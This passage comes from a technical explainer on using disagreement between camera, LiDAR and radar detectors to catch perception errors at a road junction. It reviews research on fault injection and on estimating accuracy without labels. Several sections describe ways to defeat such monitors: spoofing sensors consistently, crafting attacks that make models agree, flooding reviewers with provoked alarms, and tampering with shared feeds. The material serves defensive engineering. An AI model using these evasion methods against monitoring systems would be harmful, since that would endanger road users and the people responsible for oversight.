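| Camera alone | 64.8 | 69.7 |
| Several detectors, outputs pooled | 58.0 | 67.0 |
| Several detectors, conflicts resolved | 70.9 | 69.8 |
| Camera and LiDAR features merged in one network | 70.2 | 70.0 |

Pooling the outputs without resolving conflicts scored lower than either sensor alone on both datasets, which supports Musk's warning about contention. But on nuScenes, resolving the conflicts raised the score to about 6 points above the camera's, and a network that merged the camera and LiDAR features did almost as well. On Waymo, neither method beat the camera by more than 0.3 points.

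This was not a controlled test because the methods used different detectors and the pooled set already included the merged network. The score measures detection accuracy, not crashes or unnecessary braking. A fairer test would run the same vehicle software on the same routes with and without each extra sensor, and count the errors each sensor prevented and the needless stops it caused.

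## Allowing for deliberate deception of the sensors

Dirt on a lens causes errors by accident, but an attacker can choose which errors to cause and may look for ones that raise no alarm. An *adversarial attack* is a deliberate change to a model's input that makes the model give a wrong answer. The change can be digital or physical, such as a printed patch on a vehicle. *Spoofing* means sending a sensor false signals so that it reports something that isn't there.

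### Why a second sensor makes deception harder

Suppose someone changes a truck's appearance so that the camera service labels it "car". The change may not affect the LiDAR, which measures shape. If the LiDAR service still mislabels 5% of objects and spreads its errors evenly across the wrong labels, it will also label only 1.25% of the altered trucks "car". The monitor then raises an alarm for 98.75% of them, the same share as for independent accidental errors. If the change also causes the LiDAR service to label half of the trucks "car", and the service errs as before on the rest, the share drops to about 49%.

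The operator can't estimate that share from ordinary traffic, because the repeat rate there is measured on accidental errors. An attacker can try many alterations, keep one that misleads both services, and use it every time. An extra source still makes the attack harder, since the alteration has to work on one more sensor. But multiplying the services' error rates no longer gives the chance of a silent error.

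The protection also depends on keeping the answers separate. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) attacked networks that merge camera and LiDAR features by altering only the camera's input. LiDAR contributes more to 3D detection in such networks, yet the attack could still make them miss a chosen vehicle. A separate LiDAR classifier would have received an unaltered point cloud and might well have detected the vehicle, and a monitor could then have compared that result with the merged one.

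### Radar, camera and transponder on an uncrewed ship

In *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, Walter, Barrett and Tam test a comparison of this kind on data from an uncrewed vessel off Plymouth, England. They designed the comparison to help people who control such vessels from shore. It uses a camera, a radar and the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity, position and size by radio. AIS has no built-in security, so false messages are easy to send.

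One detector for each source finds *contacts*, meaning possible vessels or other objects, and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. Three checks then adjust that confidence:

- The multisensor check looks for a matching contact from another source where there should be one, such as a radar echo for a large ship within range.
- The position check tests whether the matched contacts are close enough together in a common view.
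- The metadata check compares the ship's size in the AIS message with the size of the radar echo. A supposed oil tanker should fail if the radar shows something as small as a buoy.

Each check adds a fixed amount to the confidence if the contact passes and subtracts the same amount if it fails:

C_final = C₀ ± δ₁ ± δ₂ ± δ₃,

where C₀ is the detector's confidence and the developer chooses δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃. The system keeps the result between 0 and 1 and shows it to the remote operator. It doesn't remove any contacts.

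The amount by which each check changes a contact's confidence needs to be chosen carefully. Suppose a false AIS message describes a tanker at the position of a buoy, and the contact starts with a confidence of 0.6. If each check is worth 0.2, the contact gains 0.2 for having a radar echo and 0.2 for the echo's position, but loses 0.2 because the echo is the wrong size for a tanker. Its confidence rises to 0.8 even though the metadata check correctly found the mismatch. To lower the contact's confidence, the metadata check would have to count for more than the other two combined.

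Walter and colleagues measured the results by *mean squared loss*. They squared the difference between each contact's confidence and the truth (1 for a real contact, 0 for a false one), then averaged the squares. Lower values are better.

| Test | Detectors alone | With the three checks | Another defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.17 | 0.12 | |
| Patches aimed at the camera detector | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 (adversarial training) |
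| Changes aimed at the radar and AIS detectors | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 (JPEG compression) |
| 1 spoofed AIS or radar contact | 0.51 | 0.00 | |
| 3 spoofed contacts | 0.64 | 0.51 | |
| 5 spoofed contacts | 0.62 | 0.44 | |

Without an attack, the checks raised confidence in real contacts on average, because most contacts had support from another source. But the range of errors also grew from 0.62 to 0.77, so at least one real contact must have ended with a confidence below 0.23. A small boat without a transponder could end up with a confidence this low if the system wrongly expects an AIS message from it.

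The checks worked best against patches that made the camera detector report objects that weren't there. No radar or AIS contact matched these objects, so the failed checks reduced the confidence in them to zero. *Adversarial training*, which adds attacked images to the training data, only cut the loss to 0.20 and slightly reduced the detector's normal accuracy.

The result was much weaker when the attack produced false contacts for both the radar and AIS detectors. Average confidence in those contacts fell from 0.69 to 0.54, and half of them kept a confidence above about 0.46. One reason may be that all three detectors read the same image, which combines all three displays. An altered image can therefore contain false radar and AIS contacts that appear to confirm each other.

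JPEG compression, which discards fine detail from an image, did better on this test. It removed much of the attacker's change and cut the loss to 0.20, although its results varied more from case to case. Walter and colleagues warn that compression can also erase small, distant vessels. It also wouldn't help against a false AIS message, because in that case the image correctly shows what the receiver got.

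The checks removed all of the loss with one spoofed contact, but only about 20% with three and 29% with five. These results don't support the paper's claim that the defence improves as the number of spoofed contacts rises because the checks have more information to work with. Several false radar and AIS contacts may match one another, whereas a lone false contact has nothing to match.

The same loss on confidence can correspond to different detection rates. For 100 false contacts, a loss of 0.25 could mean that all of them had a confidence of 0.5, or that 25 had a confidence of 1 and the other 75 had 0. An operator who responds to contacts above 0.6 would respond to none in the first case and 25 in the second. To plan a response, the operator needs to know how many false contacts pass the threshold and how many real ones fall below it.

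The comparison also added about 0.18 seconds per image: the unoptimised system took about 0.28 seconds, compared with 0.10 for the detectors alone. That delay hardly matters for a slow ship, but a car moving at 20 metres per second would travel 3.6 metres in that time.

### Attacks on the camera or the radar

In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) investigated which sensor is the better target for an attacker. They tested five networks that merge camera and radar data, two for detecting objects and three for estimating distance. Using nuScenes data, they simulated eight attacks that blur or distort the camera image and three that corrupt the radar data. They attacked only one sensor at a time.

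The table compares the strongest vertical blur, one of the most damaging camera attacks, with the largest error in the radar's reported distances. It gives the change in mean average precision for detection and the change in average error for distance estimation.

| Network | Task | Camera attack | Radar attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Detection | Precision −25% | Precision −4% |
| CRN | Detection | Precision −25% | Precision −8% |
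| RC-PDA | Distance | Error +116% to +175% | Error +21% |
| Cam&mmWave | Distance | Error +412% | Error +13% |
| DORN | Distance | Error +333% | Error +17% |

The other radar attacks also did little damage. Removing 70% of the radar points lowered CRN's precision by about 3% and raised the distance errors by 2% to 4%. The attack strengths on the two sensors are not directly comparable, but the gap in damage is large enough to suggest that these networks depend mainly on the camera.

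Zhou and colleagues also conclude that moderate attacks are enough to cause severe failures. For distance estimation, they report that even the weakest vertical blur raised the error of Cam&mmWave, the most sensitive network, by 251%. The same blur raised DORN's error by about 104% and RC-PDA's by 37% to 48%, which are still large increases.

The detection results may understate the danger. Under almost all the strong camera attacks, precision levelled off at about 25% below normal, even as the attacks grew stronger. Zhou and colleagues altered only the images from the front camera, and nuScenes vehicles have six cameras. The remaining precision may therefore have come largely from the other five.

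The networks resist radar attacks partly because they discard much of the radar data. According to Zhou and colleagues, the detection networks commonly find possible objects in the image first and then keep only the radar measurements that match them. This removes false echoes, but it also removes a genuine echo from a car that the camera has missed, and the monitor needs that echo to detect that the sensors disagree. At the junction, the monitor should therefore use a radar service that does not filter its detections against the camera's.

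Zhou and colleagues propose using disagreement as a running signal of reliability. If the camera estimates an object's distance as d_c and the radar as d_r, with uncertainties σ_c and σ_r, they measure the disagreement as

|d_c − d_r| / (σ_c + σ_r + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The system could make similar comparisons of position and motion, then rely less on a sensor that seems unreliable. It wouldn't need to recognise the type of attack.

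Suppose the camera puts a truck at 20 metres, with an uncertainty of 1.5 metres, and the radar puts it at 26 metres, with an uncertainty of 0.5 metres. The score is 6/2 = 3. If an attack blurs the image and raises the camera's uncertainty to 5.5 metres, the score drops to 6/6 = 1, although the distances still differ by 6 metres. A monitor that used only this score would become less sensitive during the attack. The proposal therefore also tracks each sensor's uncertainty, but an attacked sensor can report a wrong distance with low uncertainty, so neither signal is enough alone.

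Zhou and colleagues point out that a high score doesn't identify the corrupted sensor. They suggest predicting the current scene from earlier frames and the vehicle's own movement, then checking which sensor departs from the prediction. This could expose a camera whose picture suddenly changes. It would help less if the deception had been in place since the object first came into view, because the prediction would already include it. They present all of this as a direction for research and have not tested it.

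### One object that misleads several sensors

A physical object can defeat the comparison if it misleads every sensor that observes it. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) challenges the assumption that an attacker can't deceive all the sensors at once. It describes a 3D-printed object that camera-and-LiDAR driving systems fail to detect, so that a car could crash into it. The attack worked from different vehicle positions and also worked against other fusion algorithms. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) reports that the object evaded every fusion-based detector in the tests.

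*Navigating Threats* (2024), an earlier survey, describes a study in which attacking camera and LiDAR together worked better than attacking either alone. It also reports a single object that misled camera, LiDAR and radar. Adding a radar to the junction would therefore rule out some, but not all, of the objects that deceive the camera and LiDAR.

An attacker may not need to deceive a second sensor. Both surveys describe an attack from 2022 that spoofed only the LiDAR, yet kept its false data consistent with the camera image. It compromised all eight algorithms tested, including some that fused camera and LiDAR, and existing defences did not detect it. A camera judges distance poorly, so it can appear to support a LiDAR detection that is in the wrong place. Agreement on class and direction alone should therefore carry less weight than agreement that also includes distance, ideally with a radar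 or a second camera across the road.

Khan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, added matching false data to the camera image and the LiDAR point cloud, so that both sensors appeared to detect the same nonexistent object. A monitor that compared them would find no contradiction. Because Khan inserted the data digitally instead of attacking working sensors, the test shows how a fusion system responds when both inputs are false, but not how easily someone could produce those inputs on a real road.

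If an object is hidden from both the camera and LiDAR services, a monitor that compares labels has no labels to compare. At a fixed installation, however, the operator knows what the empty junction looks like, and a hidden object will often still block part of the road surface behind it. The monitor could flag a patch of road from which the usual LiDAR echoes are missing, even if no service has reported anything there. Puddles and wet asphalt can also weaken those echoes, so the operator would have to test how many false alarms this causes.

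### Attacks that carry over to another model

An attack prepared for one model *transfers* if it also works on another. Transfer matters most when two services read the same feed. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) measured transfer between 11 camera models on 1,000 driving images. Six of the models draw a box around each object, and five mark its outline.

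An attack on one of the box models cut its precision from 30.2 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 100. The same images cut the precision of an outline model from 19.8 to 1.5. The two models perform different tasks, but both use ResNet-50 as their *backbone*, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. The precision of another box model, which differed from the first mainly in its backbone, fell only from 31.8 to 17.0. Using models with different tasks therefore gives little protection if they share a backbone.

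Chen and colleagues then used disagreement between a box model and an outline model to detect attacked images. A detection counts as consistent if both models report an object with the same label in nearly the same place. Suppose the box model finds 10 objects, the outline model finds 8, and 6 of these match. The consistent shares are 0.60 and 0.75. The score is their harmonic mean,

2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67.

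The system treats an image as attacked if the score is below a threshold.

Surprisingly, the best pairs had similar backbones and reached an AUROC of 99.9%, while all 30 pairs were above 85%. The attack transferred between similar models but corrupted their outputs differently, so one might detect dozens of false riders where the other detected only a few. Similar models also agree more on unaltered images, which makes a sudden disagreement easier to see.

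The earlier advice to choose sources whose errors differ still holds. Two similar models may reveal that an image is false, but both lost almost all their accuracy, so neither can supply the right answer. The model with a different backbone kept about half of its precision. A similar pair is enough for a system that only needs to reject the image, but a system that has to keep working needs a source that the attack doesn't affect.

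### An attacker who knows about the comparison

An informed attacker can try to make both models give wrong answers that agree. Chen and colleagues tested this on one pair of models. The table gives each model's precision and the consistency score.

| Images | Box model | Outline model | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Attack on the box model | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
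| Attack on both models | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Attack on both, aiming for agreement | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The informed attack raised consistency to 0.52 but did slightly less damage to each model. The AUROC fell no lower than 0.95 across the settings that Chen and colleagues report, so the comparison still separated most attacked images from unaltered ones. This pair of models had different backbones and was not among the pairs that had scored 99.9%, so the difference between that score and 0.95 doesn't measure how much the attacker gained.

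A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can still have a serious weakness. Suppose 90% of attacked images score below every unaltered image, while the other 10% have scores indistinguishable from those of unaltered images. The AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. An attacker who could test images in advance would use only those in the 10%. Chen and colleagues also think their attack could be improved at pushing the models toward agreement, so the AUROC may be lower against a better attack.

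All of this evidence comes from one camera. Fooling both a camera and a LiDAR is probably harder, because the attacker has to make two different physical measurements agree, but the experiment didn't test this. Walter and colleagues came closer to testing it by attacking several sources at once, though they don't describe an attacker who adjusts the false contacts to pass all three checks.

Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies from 2019 to 2025 on attacks against the perception systems of self-driving vehicles. Only 16 of them proposed defences designed for attacks on several sensors or on fusion. Many recommended sensor fusion against an attack on one sensor without testing whether it would stop that attack, let alone a coordinated one.

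*Safety in Embodied AI* lists newer defences. MMCert (2024) is *certified*, meaning it comes with a mathematical guarantee for changes up to a stated size. It was tested on videos of human actions (Kinetics-400) and images of food (Food-101), so the results don't establish how well it would protect a vehicle. A 2026 method by El-Fatyany moderates the inputs to camera-and-LiDAR detectors and was tested on driving data. Until someone tests such methods against attackers who adapt to them, the operator should treat agreement between sensors as weak evidence wherever an attack is likely.

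### A corrupted feed or network

Separate sensors don't help if an attacker can change their data on the way to the services. *Security Issues for Distributed Fusion in Coalition Environments* (Cirincione, Verma and colleagues, 2018) lists attacks on the data used for fusion and on the links between devices and the computers that combine their results. If the junction's camera, LiDAR and radar all send data through one roadside computer, someone who controls that computer could supply all three services with a consistent but false scene.

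The monitor can compare only the data it receives. If each sensor adds a digital signature to its data, the services can verify that the data came from that sensor and that nobody changed it afterwards. A signed time and sequence number also help reveal old or missing data. The signing keys must stay in the sensors, because a roadside computer that holds them could sign false data. Signatures don't protect against a physical object that deceives the sensor, because the sensor will sign the false measurement.

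An attacker may also block a feed instead of changing it. If the LiDAR data stops arriving, the monitor has no second label to compare, so it raises no disagreement alarm. The monitor should then report that the check is unavailable, as in satellite navigation. Sending the LiDAR data over a separate link would make it harder to block both feeds at once.

In a coalition, the false answers may come from a partner's own service. If partners share only labels, other members can't inspect the recording behind a suspicious answer. Trust estimates may not expose several compromised services that agree with one another. The operator therefore needs to control the sensor, software and network of at least one source.

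### Alarms that an attacker provokes

An attacker can also cause many harmless contradictions, setting off the monitor's alarms until people ignore them or turn the monitor off.

At 30 seconds each, one reviewer can check the junction's 969 alarms from two independent sources in about eight hours. If an attacker provokes another 2,000, the reviewer can check only about a third of the total in that time. The camera is wrong in 494 of the original alarms, and if the reviewer picks alarms at random, about 333 of those errors go unchecked. Raising the threshold to bring the workload back down would in effect let the attacker choose the new threshold, and would also hide real errors.

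An automatic response can be just as easy to exploit. If the system gives less weight to any source that often disagrees, someone who can't deceive the radar might still get it ignored by repeatedly deceiving the camera. If vehicles stop whenever their sensors conflict, anyone who can cause a conflict can stop traffic, and a poster was enough to stop the test car.

Walter and colleagues mention a related risk that they did not test. An attacker might fill the display with so many contacts that matching them overloads the computer and crashes it. A system could limit the number of contacts it processes at once, but it should then warn the operator when some are not being checked. Otherwise the attacker could use false contacts to push a real one out of the queue unnoticed.

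The junction's operator can make provoked alarms less effective by grouping them. Two thousand contradictions in one lane, all between the camera and the LiDAR, probably have one cause and need one investigation. The operator can send someone to look at that lane while the reviewer continues with alarms from elsewhere. The operator should reserve part of the reviewer's time for contradictions that involve pedestrians or cyclists, so that a large number of contradictions about trucks can't displace them.

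The system shouldn't automatically raise its threshold or switch off a source when alarms increase. A person should approve any such change, give it an end date and check a sample of the alarms it suppresses. Slowing a vehicle down also gives an attacker less control over traffic than an emergency stop does.

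## Testing the monitor and watching it in use

Before relying on the monitor, the operator needs to know how many errors it catches and how many of its alarms are real. Measuring both requires labelled objects that were not used to set the threshold, because a threshold tuned on one set will look better on that set than on new traffic.

### What to measure on labelled objects

Suppose the operator labels a fresh random sample of 2,000 junction objects and gets the same counts as in the earlier calibration table. The camera mislabels 100 objects, and the monitor catches 77 of them if it raises an alarm whenever divergence is at least 0.2. It raises 150 alarms in total, and the camera is wrong in 51% of them.

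The LiDAR may be wrong in many of the other alarms, so the operator should also record the share of alarms in which at least one source is wrong. For alarms triggered by contradictory labels, that share should be 100% if detections are paired correctly and the services define their classes the same way. If reviewers check 200 such alarms and find a wrong label in only 170, the other 30 come from incorrect pairing or mismatched definitions, which the operator can fix without changing the services.

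AUROC summarises all thresholds in one number. For this sample it is about 0.89, counting two objects in the same row of the table as a tie. Despite this high value, 17 of the 100 errors have a divergence below 0.05. To catch 95 errors, the operator would have to review every object above 0.05 and about 1,200 of the 1,700 below it. AUROC is useful for comparing two scores, but the operator should choose between monitors by how many errors each catches at a manageable number of alarms.

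The operator also needs the silent error rate (the share of agreed labels that are wrong) for each class, distance and type of weather. The monitor's coverage matters too, because if the LiDAR returns no answer for 30% of objects in heavy rain, the catch rate for the other 70% doesn't show how well the monitor works in heavy rain overall.

### Labelling a sample of agreed objects

Alarm logs cannot be used to measure the silent error rate because they omit errors that raise no alarm. In the earlier example, the LiDAR repeats 40% of the camera's 500 errors, so only 300 raise an alarm. A reviewer who checks every alarm will find those 300 but miss the other 200, so the catch rate calculated from the log would be 100%.

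Corrada-Emmanuel points out that complete agreement between classifiers doesn't rule out any combination of accuracies. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about groups of AI agents that pick relevant items from a larger collection. Without assumptions about the agents, only judging the items they didn't select shows how much they missed.

Adding more sources doesn't remove the need to test the monitor. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 language models judged how pairs of sentences relate in three datasets. All 32 contradicted the human answer on 38, 8 and 4 items. Independent errors would have produced far fewer than one such item in each dataset. The paper cautions that some items may be harder than others, so the result doesn't identify a specific shared fault.

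The operator therefore has to have someone label a random sample of agreed objects. If the true silent error rate is r, the chance of finding no errors in n objects is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence limit on r of roughly 3/n. If a sample of 3,000 agreed objects contains no errors, the operator can conclude only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

Finding a serious problem takes far fewer labels. When the LiDAR repeats 40% of the camera's errors, about 2.1% of agreed labels are wrong, and a sample of 140 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong label. If the errors are independent, about 0.07% are wrong, and a sample of 3,000 still has a 12% chance of including no wrong labels. The number of labels needed keeps rising as the target error rate falls, which is why Gottschalk and colleagues consider direct statistical proof of safe driving nearly impossible.

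Rare conditions need their own samples. If cyclists at night make up 1% of agreed objects, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them. Even if the operator finds no errors among those 30, the silent error rate for night-time cyclists could be as high as 9.5%. The operator can deliberately label more of these objects, but must then weight the results by how common each group is. Suppose instead that night-time cyclists are 2% of agreed objects, and the operator finds 20 errors in 1,000 of them and 2 errors in 1,000 other objects. The overall error rate is 0.02 × 2% + 0.98 × 0.2% = 0.24%. Pooling the raw counts would give 1.1%.

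Human labels also contain errors. If annotators mislabel 1% of objects, about 30 objects in a sample of 3,000 will be wrongly counted as silent errors. The d/2 bound also applies to annotators, so if two of them disagree on 4% of objects, at least one has an error rate of 2% or more. A second annotator should check every object on which the first contradicts the services, and some on which they agree.

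This check is needed even when the services all contradict the annotator. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) looked for such cases in MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. On 134 questions, every usable model answer was the same and differed from the official one. The paper calls these only candidates for a wrong label because the models share errors. When two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% after the researchers shuffled the pairing of items.

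### Estimating the objects that every source missed

A sample of agreed detections also leaves out objects that no source detected. *Capture-recapture*, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, seems to offer a way to estimate how many objects were missed. Suppose both sources find *a* objects, the camera alone finds *b* and the LiDAR alone finds *c*. If the camera's chance of finding an object doesn't depend on whether the LiDAR found it, the number that both miss is *bc/a*.

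We can check this formula against Cao and colleagues' nuScenes results. Both detectors found 37.8% of the objects, the camera alone found 8.6%, and the LiDAR alone found 22.4%. The formula gives 8.6 × 22.4/37.8 = 5.1% for the share that both missed. The true share, known only because people had labelled the objects, was 31.2%.

The estimate is so low because small, distant and hidden objects are hard for both detectors. When both tend to detect the same objects, bc/a is only a minimum. *Multi-Agent Screening* notes that adding more lists doesn't determine the missing number without an assumption about how the lists are related. At the junction, someone should instead choose random moments from the recordings and mark every road user, whether or not a service reported it.

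### Injecting faults

Random samples contain few rare faults. *Fault injection* adds them deliberately, either by altering recorded sensor data or by disturbing a simulated or real sensor. Testers know when the fault began, so they can measure how the system responds.

In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested Baidu Apollo, an industrial driving system that combines camera and LiDAR. They modelled "active" faults, such as a cracked lens or a LiDAR knocked out of position, and "passive" faults, such as raindrops or a strong light shining into the sensor. Sixteen of the fault types affect the camera.

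To simulate raindrops, the method draws slanted streaks on the image. Inside a streak, each pixel keeps a share t of its original brightness, and the rest is random noise. Changing t, the angle and the number of streaks produces a wide range of rain to test.

Tian and colleagues ran each driving scenario with and without the fault. This comparison is needed because a simulated car may also crash when its sensors work properly. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the most promising settings, to search for faults that made the vehicle drive unsafely. More than 60% of the violations they found in simulation also occurred in tests with a real vehicle. This supports the fault models, but a sizeable minority of the simulated violations may not occur on the road.

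Their tests measured the vehicle's behaviour. The operator can test a disagreement monitor by replaying the same recordings through the services with and without a fault and counting the new errors and alarms. The table gives invented results for the junction.

| Injected fault | New wrong camera labels | Of these, labels that raise an alarm | New alarms when both services are right |
|---|---|---|---|
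| Raindrops on the camera lens | 200 | 190 | 0 |
| Fog in both feeds | 200 | 90 | 10 |
| LiDAR clock 0.1 seconds slow | 0 | 0 | 150 |

The raindrops and the fog cause the same number of camera errors, but the monitor catches 95% of the errors caused by raindrops and only 45% of those caused by fog. A test that injected faults into one sensor at a time would not show this difference. The slow clock causes bad pairings but no wrong labels.

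*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger set of faults, grouped by cause as hardware, environmental, calibration, software or "synergistic", meaning that several causes combine. Its open-source toolkit has 94 routines: 41 for cameras, 27 for LiDAR and 26 for radar, which few earlier tools covered. Each routine has four levels of severity, so a tester can check whether the alarm comes before or after the services start making errors.

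The toolkit can also inject a fault for a continuous run of frames and record its type, severity and affected component in each frame. The operator can use these records to measure how long the monitor takes to react. The records don't show which objects were misclassified, because a service may still classify an object correctly through a dirty lens. The operator still needs labelled objects to identify those errors.

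The routines imitate symptoms. Possenti and colleagues demonstrate them with examples from one driving dataset but don't measure how well a fusion system performs on the altered data. If a tester adds light fog to the camera image and dense fog to the LiDAR data, the services may disagree in ways that real fog would not cause. Attacks need separate tests because an attacker, unlike the weather, adapts to the monitor.

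### Estimating accuracy without labels

Because labels are expensive, researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy from agreement alone. The calculation is simplest with two classes. Suppose the junction's camera, LiDAR and radar services only decide whether an object is a vehicle or a vulnerable road user. Each is equally accurate on both classes, and their errors are independent. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be their accuracies, and a₁₂ the share of objects on which the camera and LiDAR agree. Two services agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

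a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

which we can rearrange as 2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1). The other two pairs have equations of the same form. Multiplying the two equations that involve the camera and dividing by the LiDAR-radar equation leaves only the camera's accuracy:

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

If the camera and LiDAR agree on 86% of objects, the camera and radar on 81.5%, and the LiDAR and radar on 78%, the accuracies are 95% for the camera, 90% for the LiDAR and 85% for the radar. The square root could also be negative, which would make the accuracies 5%, 10% and 15%. The operator has to rule that out by assuming the services do better than chance.

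The accuracy estimates depend heavily on the services making errors independently. Suppose the LiDAR and radar services begin to share errors, so that they are wrong together on 7.5% of objects instead of 1.5%. Their agreement rises to 90%, although each service is as accurate as before. The formula now gives estimates of 88% for the camera, 98% for the LiDAR and 92% for the radar. The camera is actually the most accurate of the three but gets the lowest estimate, and all three estimates look plausible.

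Errors common to every service have a different effect, raising all the estimates because the calculation counts these errors as correct answers. If the LiDAR and radar repeated all of the camera's errors and made their other errors independently, the estimates would be about 100%, 95% and 90%, each five points too high.

Some failures are easier to spot because they produce impossible estimates. If the LiDAR and radar agreed on only 70% of objects and the other agreement rates stayed the same, the formula would give the camera an accuracy of 103%, so at least one assumption would have to be false. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) proposes using a fourth service as another check. Each group of three gives its own estimates, and in the paper's experiments these conflicted when errors were strongly correlated. At the junction, the camera's estimated accuracy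 would be 88% using the group with the LiDAR and radar, but 95% using either group that included the camera and an independent fourth service. This conflict would expose the errors that the LiDAR and radar share, but not errors that all four services made together.

Dawid and Skene (1979) addressed this problem in medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, they estimated each observer's error rates when a patient's true answer was not available. The EM algorithm starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority's. It estimates each observer's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. The method handles more than two classes, but its basic form also assumes that observers err independently given the true class.

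Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, solved the two-class problem with matrix methods that use the same kind of product structure as the formula above. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, used agreement rates to estimate accuracy on two real datasets and reported estimates within a few percent of the true values. A 2017 paper with the same main title adds logical constraints between classes and reports better results than competing methods.

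In *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2023) accepts the agreement equations of Platanios and colleagues but argues that their solution for independent classifiers contains a mathematical error. His method uses counts of how often three two-class classifiers produce each of the eight possible patterns of answers. It allows each classifier a different accuracy on each class and yields two candidate solutions, one of which is correct if the errors are independent. Estimates from classifiers that passed his independence checks were sometimes within 1% of the truth, but even small correlations remained a problem.

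Unequal classes make that problem worse. In Corrada-Emmanuel's analysis, the effect of a small correlation on the estimates includes a term that grows as a classifier's accuracy on a class approaches how often it uses that label overall. Suppose a service is 90% accurate on both classes. If half the objects are vehicles, it labels 50% of all objects "vehicle", which is 0.40 below its accuracy. If 95% are vehicles, it labels 86% of all objects "vehicle", so the gap falls to 0.04 and the term for that class becomes ten times larger. The method is therefore difficult to use at a junction with many cars and few pedestrians.

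In his later work, he stopped seeking exact estimates and worked out only what the answers rule out. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) describes an alarm that can prove from unlabelled data that at least one classifier is malfunctioning. In the 2025 version, Corrada-Emmanuel applied the idea to two judges, GPT-4 and a panel of people, who had each compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers. From the counts alone, he proved that the two could not both be more than 46% accurate on every type of verdict. GPT-4's real accuracy on ties was 14% or less, so the proof was valid but gave little idea of how bad the problem was.

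*Exploiting Redundancy for Reliability Analysis of Sensor Perception in Automated Driving Vehicles* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2020) pursued the same goal for vehicle sensors. The group's approach uses Bayesian inference to learn each sensor's reliability from the overlap between sensors, so a carmaker could in principle learn it from ordinary fleet data. Early tests used simulated data. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* (Kryda, Berk and colleagues, 2021) then tested the approach on real data from an area observed by five sensors. The estimates had the right order of magnitude but did not match the true reliabilities exactly.

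*Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) reports a further test on Waymo data in which the estimates were close with some parameter settings but not with others. An operator without labels would have no obvious way to tell which settings to trust. *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information* identifies the same difficulty of checking, without reference truth, whether the statistical model is appropriate.

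Agreement can still track accuracy closely when the sources mostly answer correctly. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four AI models, each in two modes, on eye-chart symbols. One model agreed with the consensus on 97.2% of symbols and was correct on 97.0%, while another agreed on 44.2% and was correct on 43.0%. The correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.998 across all eight combinations of model and mode. The consensus included each model's own answers, which raised agreement slightly. On a chart where every symbol pointed right, the models also shared a tendency to answer "right", so they would have agreed whether or not they had read the symbols.

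Between labelled samples, these methods let the operator keep checking for changes with little effort. If the estimates suddenly change, then the services, their shared errors or the traffic has changed, and the operator can label a new sample to find out which.

### Monitors that need only one source

Other monitors don't compare sources, so they can sometimes catch an error that every source shares. The simplest checks each service's confidence score. If the camera and LiDAR services both label an object "bus" with a score of 0.4, the labels agree, but the low scores suggest that the label may be wrong. This monitor would still miss a shared error if both services were confident.

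A monitor can also check consistency over time. An object can't change from a truck to a bus between frames, so if both services change their answer together, both are wrong in at least one frame. The same check can flag it when a pedestrian vanishes in the middle of the road. It misses errors that persist, such as when a tarpaulin makes a truck look like a bus from every angle.

Some monitors use a network's *activations*, the internal values it calculates before producing an output. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes one for a LiDAR detector. It summarises selected activations with simple statistics, such as their mean and maximum. A small network then takes the summaries from four successive frames and estimates the chance that the detector has missed at least one road user ahead. The monitor can flag a possible miss even when neither the detector's output nor a second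 sensor shows a problem.

The table shows their results on 6,019 nuScenes frames, of which 918 contained a miss. The last column gives the share of frames without a miss that the monitor flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the frames with a miss.

| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms at 95% caught |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's highest confidence score | 0.436 | 96% |
| The same score averaged over four frames | 0.423 | 96% |
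| Distance from normal activation patterns | 0.617 | 87% |
| Activations from one frame | 0.686 | 82% |
| TRIM, activations from four frames | 0.704 | 76% |

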